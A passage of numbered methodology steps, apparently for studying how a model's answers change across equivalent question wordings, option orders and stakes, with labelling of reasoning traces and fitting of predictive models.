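2. Take a sample of the questions that vary, plus a few that don't. Run each in at least four equivalent wordings, including different option orders, with 25 or more runs per wording. Record the wording with each answer.
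3. Where the options have payoffs, vary the stakes over at least seven levels. Otherwise, add and remove options. Set one condition aside.
4. If the traces are available, label their routes with the answers removed. Stop about 50 traces once the approach is clear, and sample at least three continuations from each.
5. Fit the models from simplest to richest, and keep the simplest one that predicts the condition set aside.
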